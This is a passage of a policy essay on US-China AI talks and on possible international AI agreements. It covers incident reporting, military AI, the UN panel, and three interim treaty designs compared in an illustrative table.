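The US-China dialogue covers how to test models before release but includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi holds that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

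The incident channel has much the same weakness as the Chernobyl notification convention, because it will depend on candid reporting. European monitoring stations could at least detect a radioactive release that no government had reported, but no comparable instrument can detect an accident inside an AI company. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A shared definition of a serious incident would be an easy improvement.

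The understanding on military AI is even looser. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent spoke of "major" military actions, which leaves open what counts as major and whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds is involved enough. The understanding does extend one from November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

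The U.S. and China use different names for the subject of their talks, according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term for AI in general, while the Chinese text says "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than today's systems. If a hurried agreement banned "super intelligence", one government could read the ban as covering almost any AI while the other read it as covering no existing AI.

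In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the dialogue's first meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can negotiate a limit. The panel could be useful after a shock if both Washington and Beijing trusted its findings, but the American vote makes that less likely.

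Private researchers have done most of the drafting, including a full draft treaty, studies of verification and Finke's terms for ending a limit. China has also proposed an international organisation. Test-ban negotiators had less text than this before the 1958 scientists' conference in Geneva, but governments had put their own names to the 1962 drafts. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

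### Three middle courses

Governments could sign an interim agreement rather than a permanent treaty or none at all. Three designs would each improve a different part of the model. The values in the table are illustrative guesses, and the last column halves the chance of repair to represent a short timeline.

| Design | f | r | c | Value of signing | Value if r halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim halt with an expiry date | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
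| Narrow ban with a standing technical body | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Framework with votes to tighten it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

**An interim halt** would stop training runs above a set size for a year or two, with inspections starting at the largest data centres. This design would have the most effect on its first day. Finke sees a fixed time limit as a possible stopgap while experts write better conditions, though the date would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Companies could also plan for the expiry date and lobby around it. A rush could follow, as it did when the superpowers' halt to nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 ended and both tested at an exceptional rate. Holding a renewal vote several months before the end and requiring limits to rise in steps would reduce the rush.

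**A narrow ban** would prohibit a few things that almost nobody defends and create a permanent body to check compliance and propose additions. It might cover AI that can copy itself and operate without human control. Finke suggests that limits on specific abilities like these might never need relaxing, because they target the danger itself instead of using computing power as a stand-in for it. But a determined cheat could still fool any existing test of such abilities.

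A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that AI needs its own institution, as nuclear technology needed the IAEA. It notes that in July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose one. A standing body could respond quickly to new evidence, as the IAEA's board did after inspectors found Iraq's secret programme. The danger is that governments would treat a narrow ban as the whole solution.

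Under a framework agreement, the parties would settle aims, data exchange and a voting rule first, and set the hard limits later. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which came before the Montreal Protocol, committed governments to research on the ozone layer without requiring any cuts in the chemicals that damage it. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for this approach and wants some limits in force from the start.

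The framework has the highest value in the table's main case but the lowest if time is short, because nearly all its value comes from later decisions. The framework also depends on the United States and China accepting that others could outvote them. Finke suggests letting a named group of parties decide when to move to the next phase, which might suit the two countries better. If both insist on a veto over every change, r might fall to 0.1, and the framework would be worth 0.14. The interim halt would then be a much better choice, even though it might end with nothing to replace it.
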